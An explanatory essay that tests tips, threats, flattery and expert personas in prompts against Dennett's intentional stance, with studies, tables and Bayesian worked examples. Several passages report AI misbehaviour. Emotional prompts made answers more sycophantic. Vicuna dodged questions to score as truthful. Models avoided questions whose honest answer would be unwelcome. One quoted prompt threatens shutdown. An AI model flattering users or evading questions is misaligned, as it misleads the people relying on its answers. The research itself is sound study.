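# Tips, threats and expert personas in prompts as a test of treating language models as agents

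## What do popular prompting tips assume about a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to a prompt, which is the text a person types in. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants that run on such models. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, users have traded advice on how to word prompts, and much of it would suit a human colleague. They suggest promising the model $200 for a perfect answer, telling it "This is very important to my career", threatening it, telling it that it is a world-famous writer, or asking it to take a deep breath before it starts on a sum.

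Someone who offers a language model money in a prompt expects better work because people who want money will work for it. This treats the model, at least for one message, as something with beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Researchers have tested most of the well-known tips, but the results are hard to interpret without knowing which belief or desire each tip assumes, and these assumptions differ considerably.

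### Where the tips came from

Tipping ChatGPT began as a joke in late November 2023, when the programmer Theia Vogel posted on X about it asking for a tip for checking some code. Another user, Abram Jackson, wondered whether a tip would improve its work, and Vogel tested the idea, according to Mauran's *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*. Vogel asked for the code of a simple convnet (a small image-recognition network) and added "I won't tip, by the way", an offer of $20 "for a perfect solution!", or the same offer with $200. Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* reproduces the request. Vogel repeated the experiment five times and measured only the length of the replies. Search Engine Journal, which calls the test "in no way scientific", reports that the $200 offer made the replies 11% longer than the plain request did. Academics took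 up the idea within weeks. Salinas and Morstatter (2024) noted in a footnote to *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* that language models "do not yet accept tips", but they tested offers from $1 to $1,000.

Threats are older. In March 2023, the blogger Max Woolf (minimaxir, 2024) was trying to make a chatbot imitate GLaDOS, the murderous computer in the game *Portal*, and follow a long list of rules. He added "or you will DIE", and by his account the bot then behaved flawlessly. Google co-founder Sergey Brin brought the idea to a far larger public on 20 May 2025. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Sergey Brin’s Interview at All-In Live from Miami* (2025), an interviewer says that he gets "sassy" with Gemini, and Brin replies offhandedly that all models, not only Google's, tend to do better if you threaten them with physical violence. Laptop Mag's *We don't circulate this much* quotes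 his example as "I'm going to kidnap you if you don't do blah-blah-blah". Brin introduced the example with the word "historically" and cited no experiment, and the conversation then returned to motor racing.

In February 2025, the programmer Simon Willison found one of the strangest well-known prompts in Windsurf, a program for writing code made by the company Codeium. He had heard that Windsurf contained an odd prompt, so he installed it and searched the program file for the word "cancer". The prompt, printed in Willison (2025), *Leaked Windsurf prompt*, tells the model that it is an expert coder who "desperately needs money for your mother's cancer treatment". It says that Codeium has "graciously" let the coder pretend to be an AI, that the coder's predecessor "was killed" for not checking their own work, and that the coder will earn $1 billion for doing the job well. A Windsurf engineer,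 Andy Zhang, answered that the prompt was purely for research and development and that no production feature used it. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, replaced Codeium with their own business school, Wharton, changed the coder to an expert at academic questions, and tested the adapted prompt on five models.

The career sentence has a more scholarly origin. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote eleven additions to ordinary requests, based on psychological theories about people. One theory concerns self-monitoring, the way people adjust their behaviour to a social situation and to how others react. Another concerns self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do a task, and was the source of phrases such as "believe in your abilities". The researchers explicitly reasoned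 that what motivates people should also motivate models, and that a well-chosen sentence would tap "into their intrinsic motivation".

A language model, not a psychologist, wrote the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind had one language model propose instructions and another use them to solve school arithmetic problems. In each round, the proposing model received the earlier instructions, sorted by how many problems the other model had solved correctly with each, along with a few sample problems and a request for a better instruction. After many rounds, a version of Google's PaLM 2 produced the "deep breath" prompt. Its second half resembles "Let's think step by step", which *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) had made famous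 as a way to get a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

Expert roles grew out of the way developers turn a language model into a chatbot in the first place.

### How a model comes to answer questions

Developers make a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or single character) in a very large collection of text. The training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) explains that a model given "The first person to walk on the Moon was" returns "Neil Armstrong" because those words are the most likely to follow in text of the kind it learned from. The same process produces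 "the Shire" when the prompt is a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed.

Such a model does not yet hold conversations. Shanahan describes the early remedy, in which the developer places a hidden passage before whatever the user types. The passage introduces a conversation between a human and "BOT, a clever and knowledgeable AI agent", and includes a couple of sample questions and answers. The most likely continuation is then something a clever and knowledgeable agent would say. This is already an expert persona, an instruction or description that presents the model as a specialist. Where it works, it does so through the statistics of text.

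Post-training, the later stage, does the same job more thoroughly. Developers train the model on examples of instructions with good replies. They also have people or other models compare replies, then adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. To make a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought without being asked, they add training on problems whose answers a program can check. Brin, in The Singju Post's transcript, credits post-training and these "thinking models" with another huge step up in AI. The most important consequence for the tips is that post-training already pushes the model towards the answer its raters or checkers would score highest, whether or not the request mentions money.

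A finished assistant usually receives a system prompt, in which the developer sets a role and rules, followed by the user's message. In his experiments, minimaxir opened the system prompt with "You are a world-famous writer", and he considers commands there much more effective than commands in a user's message. Meincke and colleagues kept a standard system prompt that calls the model "a very intelligent assistant", so even their baseline, the same question and model without the added phrase, included a small compliment.

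The same prompt can produce different answers. At each step the model assigns every possible next token a score, and the program converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The sampling temperature, T, controls how often the program picks lower-scoring tokens. A token with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T). If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the program picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At 0 it always picks the top-scoring token, which is why Salinas and Morstatter chose that setting. Meincke and colleagues left the temperature at 1 and asked each model each question 25 times under every wording.

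Someone who tries a tip once and likes the result can't tell whether the tip helped, because the second answer might have been better without it. Woolf suspects that tips do work, but concedes that confirmation bias is hard to avoid when a trivial change seems to fix a problem.

Researchers test a prompting phrase on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They run the whole set with the phrase and without it, then compare the two scores. Meincke and colleagues used two benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a doctorate in the relevant field get 65% of them right, and skilled people from other fields get 34% with free use of the web.

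### Dennett and the chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines playing against a chess computer and asks how one might predict its next move.

One could take the physical stance and predict the machine's move from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, following the electrical energy through the circuits. This would work in principle, but Dennett calls it a "pointless and herculean labor". People mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

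The design stance predicts a system's behavior from what somebody built it to do (or, for a language model, trained it to do), assuming it works properly and ignoring its physical details. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. For the chess computer, the design stance means working through the program's instructions. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for their own designers to do this.

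A person playing against a chess computer looks for the best move available to it, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expects it to play that move. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. The player predicts what the machine will do by crediting it with beliefs (the bishop stands there) and desires (to keep the rook, to win) and assuming that it acts rationally on them. This prediction is riskier than one made from the design stance, because the machine must both work as designed and have a design good enough to find the sensible move. Dennett regards the choice of stance as a practical matter. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. He also does not care whether anyone calls the ascribed states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots", because the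 prediction is the same.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets the method out as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out, on the same grounds, which desires it ought to have.
4. Predict that it will do what furthers those desires in the light of those beliefs.

He adds rules for deciding what an agent believes and wants, and how rational it is. An interpreter credits the agent with all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. People are assumed to want survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, along with whatever they believe is a means to those ends, such as money. The interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that estimate as the evidence requires.

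Under Dennett's rules for the intentional stance, we work out which desires a system ought to have from its place in the world and its purpose. A chess computer ought to want to win, since that is its purpose, and nobody expects it to play better for $200. In his 1971 paper, Dennett gives the example of creatures on a distant planet. We may credit them with beliefs and desires, which he calls "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", without supposing that they share our "inclinations, attitudes, hopes, foibles, pleasures, or outlooks". A language model's place in the world is mostly text, and its purpose is to give replies that people rate highly. A user who promises it a tip assumes that it wants what humans want, instead of working out its desires from these two facts.

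### What each tip takes for granted

Everyone sometimes takes the intentional stance towards machines, describing them as if they had beliefs and desires, and Shanahan thinks this is mostly harmless. People say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, but no one takes such talk seriously enough "to tell the mail server to try harder". People do tell language models to try harder. The table lists what a model would have to believe and want for some of the tips to work as they do on a person.

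| Phrase | Belief it needs | Desire it needs | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to tip $200 for a perfect solution!" | The user will pay, and only for good work | Money, or what money buys | Motive |
| "I'm going to kidnap you if you don't…" | The user is able and willing to do it | Freedom and safety | Motive |
| "This is very important to my career" | The user's job depends on the answer | The user's success or good opinion | Motive |
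| "You are a world-famous writer" | It has a writer's skill, or should write as if it had | None beyond doing the task | Competence |
| "Let's think step by step" | Working in stages leads to the right answer | None beyond doing the task | Procedure |
| "Take a deep breath…" | A pause will steady it | To be calm, so as to do well | Procedure |

Tips, threats and emotional appeals offer the model a motive, and the experimenters who tested them covered almost every item on Dennett's list of human desires, apparently without intending to. Woolf noticed that an offer of money assumes an AI would want money, so he also promised the model a lifetime supply of chocolate, front-row seats at a Taylor Swift concert, and true love, and threatened it with death. Meincke and colleagues threatened to punch the model, which assumes that it wants to avoid pain, and to report it to HR, which assumes that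 it cares about a career. Their threat to kick a puppy assumes that it feels sympathy. Only one of their threats fits a computer program. It came in an email, apparently from one of the researchers to another, which said that the model would "need to be shut down and replaced" unless it answered correctly in all of 100 trials. This could really happen to a model, but it is less obvious whether a model ought, in Dennett's sense, to care about it.

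The Windsurf prompt addresses the model as a human who is only pretending to be an AI. This avoids the most obvious objection, that a program has no mother, because a human could have the desires the prompt describes.

Every tip that tries to motivate a model also assumes that the model would otherwise hold back. A reward improves someone's work only if they could already have done better but lacked a reason to. This is often true of employees. Assuming that a model holds back when nobody offers it anything is a substantial claim if post-training has already pushed it towards highly rated answers.

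An expert persona instead assigns the model a competence and leaves its desires unchanged. This would be odd to try on a person, since telling a plumber that he is a physicist teaches him no physics, and a physicist doesn't need to be told. If the intentional stance is to make sense of personas, the model must already have the knowledge, and the role must indicate which part of it to use or what sort of reader to write for.

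"Let's think step by step" prescribes a procedure and assumes even less about the model. Kojima and colleagues placed the sentence after the "A:" that marks the start of the answer, so the model continued it as part of the answer rather than receiving it as a request. They then used another prompt to extract the final result. A pure text predictor could respond to this without recognizing that anyone was addressing it. Shanahan nevertheless singles out this phrase as the discovery that makes the temptation to see something human in a model "almost overwhelming".

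The deep breath tip came from Yang and colleagues' loop, which kept whatever scored well. It looks like the most human tip of all, since it presupposes nerves and lungs, but no hypothesis about the model's mind led to it. Li and colleagues instead started from theories of human motivation and wrote sentences to fit them. If one of those sentences worked, that would be some evidence for the beliefs and desires that suggested it. The deep breath tip's success does not provide that kind of evidence, because it was not chosen to fit a guess about what a model feels.

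Real prompts usually mix motive, competence and procedure. The Windsurf text assigns expertise, supplies motives in the form of a sick mother, a dead predecessor and a billion dollars, and then adds an instruction not to make "extraneous changes". Yang and colleagues' sentence combines taking a breath with working step by step. If a prompt like that raises a score, any part of it could be responsible, so an experimenter who wants to learn what a model can be said to desire has to vary the motive and keep every other word the same.

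## What would these prompts do if the model had beliefs and desires?

Suppose someone adds the promise of a $200 tip to a request, changes nothing else, and gets better answers. A desire for money would explain the improvement, but one success is weak evidence for a desire. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare two explanations that appeal to desires. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is about as simple as explaining the fall by gravity, but it makes worse predictions when circumstances change, since an apple that wanted to reach the ground would presumably roll off a table to get there. Saying that a person buys coffee because they want some is far simpler than explaining the purchase in terms of their cells, and it keeps working in new circumstances. If the café is closed, the person will probably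 look for another one.

Lederman and Mahowald discuss interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well. A good explanation must be fairly simple and hold across many possible situations. Anyone who credits a model with a desire for money should therefore work out what else that desire would lead it to do.

### What a desire for money would predict

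An agent that wants money should work at least as hard for $200 as for $20, though not necessarily ten times as hard, since it may already be doing all it can for $20. If it believes the user will pay with probability p, an offer of M dollars is worth roughly p × M to it. A $20 offer with a 50% chance of payment is worth $10, and a $1 billion offer with a one-in-a-billion chance is worth $1. The billion dollars in the Windsurf prompt could therefore motivate an agent less than a small tip would, even if the agent loves money. A good test uses several sums that are about equally believable. If scores rise at $20, fall at $50 and rise again at $100, by more than chance would produce, something other than the value of the reward is causing the changes.

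An agent acts on what it takes an offer to mean, so "A perfect answer earns you $200" should work about as well as "I'll pay you $200 if the answer is perfect". Losing a sum, however, means something different from gaining it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put short motivating sentences in front of tasks for five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In four of the five, a sentence about losing money raised performance more than one about gaining it. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, so this difference is compatible with a human-like desire for money. A difference between two phrasings of the same gain would be much harder to explain by such a desire.

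The effect should also carry over across tasks, because someone who wants $200 wants it whether the job is chemistry or translation. The effect may be larger on tasks where there is more room for improvement. But if a tip improves answers to chemistry questions and worsens answers to equally difficult history questions, a desire for money does not explain both results.

The agent also has to connect the reward with the quality of its answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. Smith and colleagues recommend testing language models in a similar way,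 by putting them in closely related situations that ought to change their beliefs. For a tip, the experimenter could write "A coin flip will decide whether you get $200." This mentions the same money, but answering well no longer helps to earn it. If it raises the score as much as the ordinary offer does, the model is not working to earn the money.

Finally, a reward can increase effort but cannot supply missing knowledge. In a language model, effort must be observable, for example as a longer chain of thought, a second check of the arithmetic, or a complete program instead of a sketch. A tip should therefore help more with putting 160 words in alphabetical order than with recalling a fact the model never learned. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) similarly distinguish what an assistant is trying to do from what the underlying model can do. They think that when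 an assistant miscounts the r's in "strawberry", it is most likely because the model doesn't know the number.

Nahum and colleagues rated effort and overall performance separately. Where a motivating sentence helped, it usually raised the effort rating more than the performance rating, as we would expect if it gave the model a motive. However, the effort ratings came from an LLM judge (a language model used to grade another's output), which may credit a long, eager answer with effort that did nothing to make it correct.

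### Four hypotheses about the model

Most popular prompting advice treats the model as a self-interested agent with human wants. On this hypothesis, the model itself wants money and safety, whatever role a prompt assigns it. Tips and threats should then work, and their effects should follow the pattern just described.

The model might instead be a helpful assistant that wants to serve the user and has no use for money. This is much closer to what developers say they are building. The first draft of OpenAI's rules for its models, presented in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), lists helping users achieve their goals as an objective. A later OpenAI post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, describes the company's aim as models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. Training may not have achieved these aims. If it has, a $200 offer should do nothing except reveal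 what the user wants. An offer of "$200 for a perfect solution" reveals that the user wants a perfect solution, so an experimenter should compare it with "I want a perfect solution" as well as with the bare request.

A third possibility is that the model portrays a human character who reacts as people in text do. In an analogy from Marks and colleagues, the language model is an author and the assistant that users talk to is a character in the author's story. A human character might work harder for money, but might also panic and perform worse when threatened. Marks and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

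One way to separate the human character from the self-interested agent is to tell the model that it is a monk who has given up all possessions, and then offer it $200. The offer should lose its effect if the desire for money belongs to the character, but not if it belongs to the model. Marks and colleagues think that post-training refines the character, and that the character may draw on fictional robots as well as people. They do not claim that it must care about money. A character refined into a devoted helper would respond to tips exactly as the helpful assistant does, so the hypothesis of a human character is a stronger claim than theirs.

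The last hypothesis is that the phrase changes the output through learned association, with no motive involved. On Shanahan's account, a language model produces likely continuations of the text it receives. Perhaps people who offer a bounty on a programming forum get more careful replies, so a model that has learned from such forums writes more carefully after a dollar sign. The exact words would then matter a great deal. "$200" might help while "two hundred dollars" did nothing, and $500 might do worse than $20.

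Learned association is hard to refute unless someone first works out which texts the phrase resembles and what usually follows them, because otherwise it fits almost any result. Lederman and Mahowald find a related weakness in the idea that language models are like libraries, which pass on what people have written and have no aims of their own. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It invented "Marion Starlight" and described a life that matches Robespierre's. They argue that an intention to use the name for Robespierre explains this more simply than copied text does. Even if they are right, a model can intend to use a name in a certain way without wanting money.

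The table gives the most natural prediction of each hypothesis for each kind of tip.

| Kind of tip | Self-interested agent | Helpful assistant | Human character | Learned association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised money | Helps, and larger believable sums help at least as much | No effect beyond what the offer reveals about the user's wishes | Helps if the character would care about money | Depends on the wording, with no orderly effect of the amount |
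| Threat | Helps if the model believes it | No effect beyond what it reveals about the user's wishes | Helps, or harms through panic or resentment | Depends on the wording |
| Emotional appeal | Little effect, unless the model expects something in return | Small gain where extra checking is possible | Helps, as it would with a sympathetic person | Depends on the wording |
| Flattery | Small gain if the model likes praise | No effect | More confidence, for better or worse | Depends on the wording |
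| Expert persona | No new motive, so no extra effort | A style closer to what the user wants | Answers as that expert would, within the model's knowledge | Output closer to text by or about experts |
| Effort instruction | Little effect without a reward or penalty | Clear gain where the model can do more | Gain if the character is conscientious | Probably longer and more elaborate output |
| "Think step by step" | Gain if the method suits the task | Same | Same | Gain if the intermediate text makes the right answer likelier |
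| "Take a deep breath" | Gain only if the model was nervous | No effect | Gain if the character calms down | Depends on the wording |

"Think step by step" does little to distinguish the four hypotheses, because we would expect a gain under all of them. Testing offers of money alongside instructions to try harder is far more informative. A self-interested agent has a reason to respond to the money but little reason to respond to a bare request for more effort, whereas a helpful assistant should respond to the request and have little reason to respond to the money.

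### How much a null result should change one's mind

A null result means that the phrase made no detectable difference from the baseline. How strongly it counts against a hypothesis depends on how surprising it would be if that hypothesis were true. Bayes' theorem makes this exact. The probability of a hypothesis H after a null result is

P(H | null) = P(H) × P(null | H) / the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses.

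The numbers in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works. Suppose someone initially gives each of the four hypotheses a probability of 25%, and that a tip can only help or do nothing. The probability of a null result is 10% if the model is a self-interested agent, 80% if it is a helpful assistant, 30% if it portrays a human character and 60% if only learned association is at work.

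| Hypothesis | Before the test | Probability of a null result | After a null result | After an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested agent | 25% | 0.1 | 6% | 41% |
| Helpful assistant | 25% | 0.8 | 44% | 9% |
| Human character | 25% | 0.3 | 17% | 32% |
| Learned association | 25% | 0.6 | 33% | 18% |

The null result is strong evidence against the self-interested agent, lowering its probability from 25% to 6%. It barely separates the helpful assistant from learned association, since the two started with equal probabilities and end at 44% and 33%. An improvement would have left a different ambiguity, with the self-interested agent only slightly ahead of the human character.

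Repeating the tip on more models would distinguish the helpful assistant from learned association very slowly. Testing paraphrases would distinguish them much faster. Suppose that ten paraphrases of "please check your work carefully" all improve the answers by about the same amount. If this result has a probability of 0.8 for a helpful assistant, which responds to the meaning, and 0.2 for learned association, which responds to the words, the odds in favor of the helpful assistant rise from 4:3 to 16:3, or more than 5:1.

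The example assumes that if a tip motivated the model, the score would probably reflect it. Defenders of the view that the model is a self-interested agent can dispute this in two ways.

### No room to improve

They can say, first, that the model wanted the money but was already doing as well as it could, which is called a ceiling effect. If a model gets 99 out of 100 easy sums right without a tip, a tip can add at most one correct answer. The ceiling can be much less obvious when the score is lower. A model that gets 60% on a chemistry test may know the answers to only 60% of the questions and may already be trying its hardest on all of them. Post-training already rewards good answers, so the model may normally make its full effort.

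A null result is much weaker evidence if the task may leave no room for improvement. Suppose, continuing with the invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of such a ceiling, in which case every hypothesis predicts a null result. For the self-interested agent, the probability of a null result rises from 0.1 to 0.55. With the other hypotheses adjusted in the same way, a null result lowers the probability of the self-interested agent hypothesis only from 25% to 19%.

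A positive control can rule out this explanation. When chemists test water for lead, they also test a sample to which they have added lead, to confirm that the test can detect it. For prompts, the control is another change to the request, on the same task and with the same model, that ought to improve the answers whether or not the model wants money. If the control raises the score and the tip does not, the model had room to improve and the tip still did not help. On multiple-choice questions, an experimenter could let the model write a longer chain of thought. An instruction to try harder is a better control, because an improvement would also show that the model was not already trying its hardest.

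*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used such a control. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese into English. Every prompt described a competition in which the winning entry would secure funding for a children's hospital. Half the prompts also ended by stressing that the competition was important and that the model needed to perform well. Three LLM judges compared the texts in pairs without knowing which prompt had produced which text. On average, they preferred the text written with the added ending about 77% of the time, excluding ties. The preference was statistically clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

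All three exceptions were translations, so a null result for another phrase is less informative for those three models on translation than for any of the seven models on essays.

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether models ignore sentences about what will happen if they win. They had the models write for a competition whose prize would fund something harmful, and compared the results with texts written for a competition with no stated cause. With outright refusals excluded, judges preferred the text written for the harmful cause only about 40% of the time, so the models evidently did respond to the consequence.

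The control has two weaknesses. The exhortation stressed how important the competition was, so it was partly an emotional appeal, and someone who believes models have human-like motives could cite its success as evidence. The exhortation also made the texts longer, by an average of 66 words for the failure reports, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. The control therefore shows that the judges could detect work that looked more thorough, but they might still have missed an improvement in accuracy that left the length unchanged.

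To guard against a ceiling in the scores, Nahum and colleagues told their LLM judge to be strict and to use the whole scale from 1 to 7. Their motivating sentences had mixed effects, but their discouraging ones reliably made the work worse. This is what one would expect if the models normally work at close to full effort, since they would then have more room to reduce their effort than to increase it. But one of the discouraging sentences told the model that "there is no point in trying hard", and the model may simply have followed this as an instruction. A drop in quality also doesn't prove that there was room for improvement, so it can't replace a positive control.

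### The wrong desires

The second reply is that the model has desires, but not for money, so the experimenter offered the wrong thing. This is fair, since Dennett's method is to work out a system's desires from its situation and purpose instead of assuming human ones.

Smith and colleagues explain why it is hard to rule out that a model has beliefs and desires. Beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so an observer who knows two of them can often work out the third. Biologists can usually guess that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, so they can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, both the desires and the beliefs are uncertain, which leaves any interpretation "very underdetermined". Suppose a $200 offer does not change a model's score. The model may not want money, it may want money but not believe the user will pay, or it may want the money and already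 be trying as hard as it can.

A positive control deals with the last of these. To separate the other two, an experimenter has to find out before the test what the model wants and whether it believes the offer.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, show how one might look for desires. They gave 20 models choices between two tasks and had each model start the one it chose, so that the choice had at least some consequence. One experiment offered a short and a long version of the same job. The models chose the short version more often when the job was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting or converting Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This gap was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They preferred well-written questions and questions from people in distress,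 and they avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all the models most preferred questions that called for the kind of thing they write when free to write anything.

These desires, if they are desires at all, are strange by human standards, and the popular tips address almost none of them. Threatening to make the model sort another 160 words if it gets the answer wrong would fit its measured preferences better than threatening to kidnap it. But when Zhou and Ackerman measured their models' preferences and then offered the outcomes as rewards, the models did no better work for the ones they had ranked highly.

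Nahum and colleagues' results with older models make the wrong-desires reply harder to defend in the case of money. The models were more likely to choose one of two tasks when it came with a $1,000 reward. A threat of punishment had the same effect. Anyone who takes choices as evidence of desires has to accept that these models had some desire for money, yet promising them money did not consistently improve their work. Someone who doubts that the models wanted money can answer that the reward and the threat simply marked a task as the important one.

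An experimenter can also check a model's beliefs in advance. Smith and colleagues showed invented scenarios from other researchers' honesty tests to three Google models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked whether such prompts were likely to appear in a real deployment. The models mostly found these scenarios much less plausible than prompts from real users. One could ask the same question about a $200 tip or a threat of kidnapping, but the answers would need some caution because the question itself may make a model suspicious.

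Understanding people normally involves revising mistaken guesses about what they want. If a friend turns down $50 for helping you move house, you might conclude that he wants you to treat him as a friend and not as hired help. This new guess is worth making because you can test its predictions: he will probably accept dinner, and a second offer of cash may annoy him.

The wrong-desires reply makes the intentional stance untestable when the only evidence for the new desire is the failure it is supposed to explain. If the model ignores money, a defender of the stance can say that it wants praise, and if it ignores praise too, that it wants something else not yet identified. We can't work out how likely a null result would be if we assume only that the model wants something. We need that probability to apply Bayes' theorem, so without it neither a null result nor an improvement can count for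 or against the claim.

A defender can also make the claim impossible to refute by saying that the model wants to produce whatever its training made likely, since this fits every possible answer to every prompt. But predicting an answer still requires working out what the training made likely, so the defender is using the design stance, and the word "wants" adds nothing to the prediction.

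## Do emotional appeals improve the answers?

Much of the belief that emotional appeals improve answers comes from a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to ordinary requests. They reported relative improvements of 8% on one collection of tasks and 115% on another, in both cases for the best phrases they tried. The average phrase helped far less, and later experiments have mostly found small effects, positive for some models and negative for others.

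### The eleven phrases

Li and colleagues called their method EmotionPrompt. It consists of putting one of these phrases after the request:

| No. | Phrase, or its gist | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a confidence score between 0 and 1 | Extra output |
| 2 | "This is very important to my career." | The user's stakes |
| 3 | "You'd better be sure." | Doubt |
| 4 | "Are you sure?" | Doubt |
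| 5 | "Are you sure that's your final answer?" and a hint to look again | Doubt, checking |
| 6 | Asks for a confidence score and reasons, and calls the task "vital to my career" | Extra output, the user's stakes |
| 7 | The question from no. 5, then "Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence." | Doubt, encouragement |
| 8 | "Embrace challenges as opportunities for growth." | Encouragement |
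| 9 | "Stay focused and dedicated to your goals." | Encouragement |
| 10 | "Take pride in your work and give it your best." | Encouragement, effort |
| 11 | "Remember that progress is made one step at a time." | Encouragement |

Only two of the eleven phrases mention anything that matters to the user. The request for a confidence score has no emotional content. Phrase 6, which did best on the harder tasks, also asks the model to explain its main reasons, and that could improve an answer even without the appeal to the user's career.

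Li and colleagues used 24 fairly simple tasks from Instruction Induction and 21 from BIG-Bench that were meant to be too hard for most models of the time. They tested Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, Llama 2, BLOOM, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, all far behind current models. They scored the BIG-Bench tasks on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert performance.

### Where the 115% comes from

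Li and colleagues added the phrases to two sets of requests. People had written one set, and a program called APE, which has a language model compose instructions, had produced the other. These are the BIG-Bench scores, averaged over the six models:

| Requests written by | No phrase | Average of the eleven phrases | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| A program | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

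With the best phrase, the first row improves by 17% and the second by 213%, a mean of 115%. The 8% for Instruction Induction is likewise the mean of four best-phrase gains, all between 7% and 9%.

Most of the 115% therefore comes from requests on which the models scored barely above random guessing. A gain of about five points is 213% of a score of 2.39, but it would be only 6% of a score of 80. Even with the best phrase, the program's requests scored lower than human-written requests without any phrase. The phrases seem to have partly made up for poor instructions, but few users start with instructions that bad.

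Picking the best phrase after seeing the scores also inflates the gain. If eleven phrases had no effect and their scores differed only by chance, the best would score, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations above the true score. For a model that gets half of 100 questions right, one standard deviation is 5 points, so the best of eleven useless phrases would appear to add about 8 points. The bias is probably smaller in Li and colleagues' data, because they tested every phrase on the same questions and averaged the scores over many tasks, but it always raises the apparent gain.

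Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, recalculated the gain for the average phrase. They got 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% over all the benchmarks. The second figure follows from the scores for requests written by people, on Instruction Induction without worked examples, on Instruction Induction with them, and on BIG-Bench:

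(51.98 + 50.02 + 10.61) / (51.65 + 47.97 + 10.16) = 1.0258

This is an average gain of 0.94 points. It somewhat understates the gain across the whole experiment because it leaves out the program's requests, where even the average phrase more than doubled the score. But it is the more relevant number for someone who writes their own prompts.

The effect also varied by model. On Instruction Induction without worked examples, the phrases on average raised ChatGPT's score from 75.20 to 76.85 but lowered GPT-4's from 80.75 to 78.96. They also lowered the scores of Flan-T5-Large and BLOOM. With five worked examples in the prompt, all six models improved, by about two points on average. This is the best evidence in the data that the phrases have a real, though modest, effect.

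Li and colleagues also asked 106 people, 90% of them students, to rate GPT-4's answers to 30 questions from 1 to 5. Answers to prompts with an emotional phrase scored 10.9% higher on average for quality, truthfulness and responsibility. GPT-4 wrote only one answer of each kind per question, so some of the difference may be luck. Raters may also have preferred a more pleasing answer to a more correct one. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel and Liang, 2026) reports that positive emotional prompts made answers more accurate and less toxic but also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

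They also tried the phrases on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out false answers. On average, the phrases raised the share of ChatGPT's answers rated truthful from 75% to 80%, and the share rated informative from 53% to 68%. Vicuna's answers also became more truthful, from 77% to 82%, but the informative share fell from 32% to 5%. After "Are you sure that's your final answer?", nearly all of Vicuna's answers were truthful and almost none were informative. A model that evades a question makes no false claims, so a high truthfulness score alone doesn't show that it is answering carefully.

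### A replication with six newer models

In June 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues ran their own test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They had found many errors in popular benchmarks, so they hand-picked 150 error-free questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks, 750 in all. They added a randomly chosen phrase from Li and colleagues to each question. They left out "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to it instead of solving the problem.

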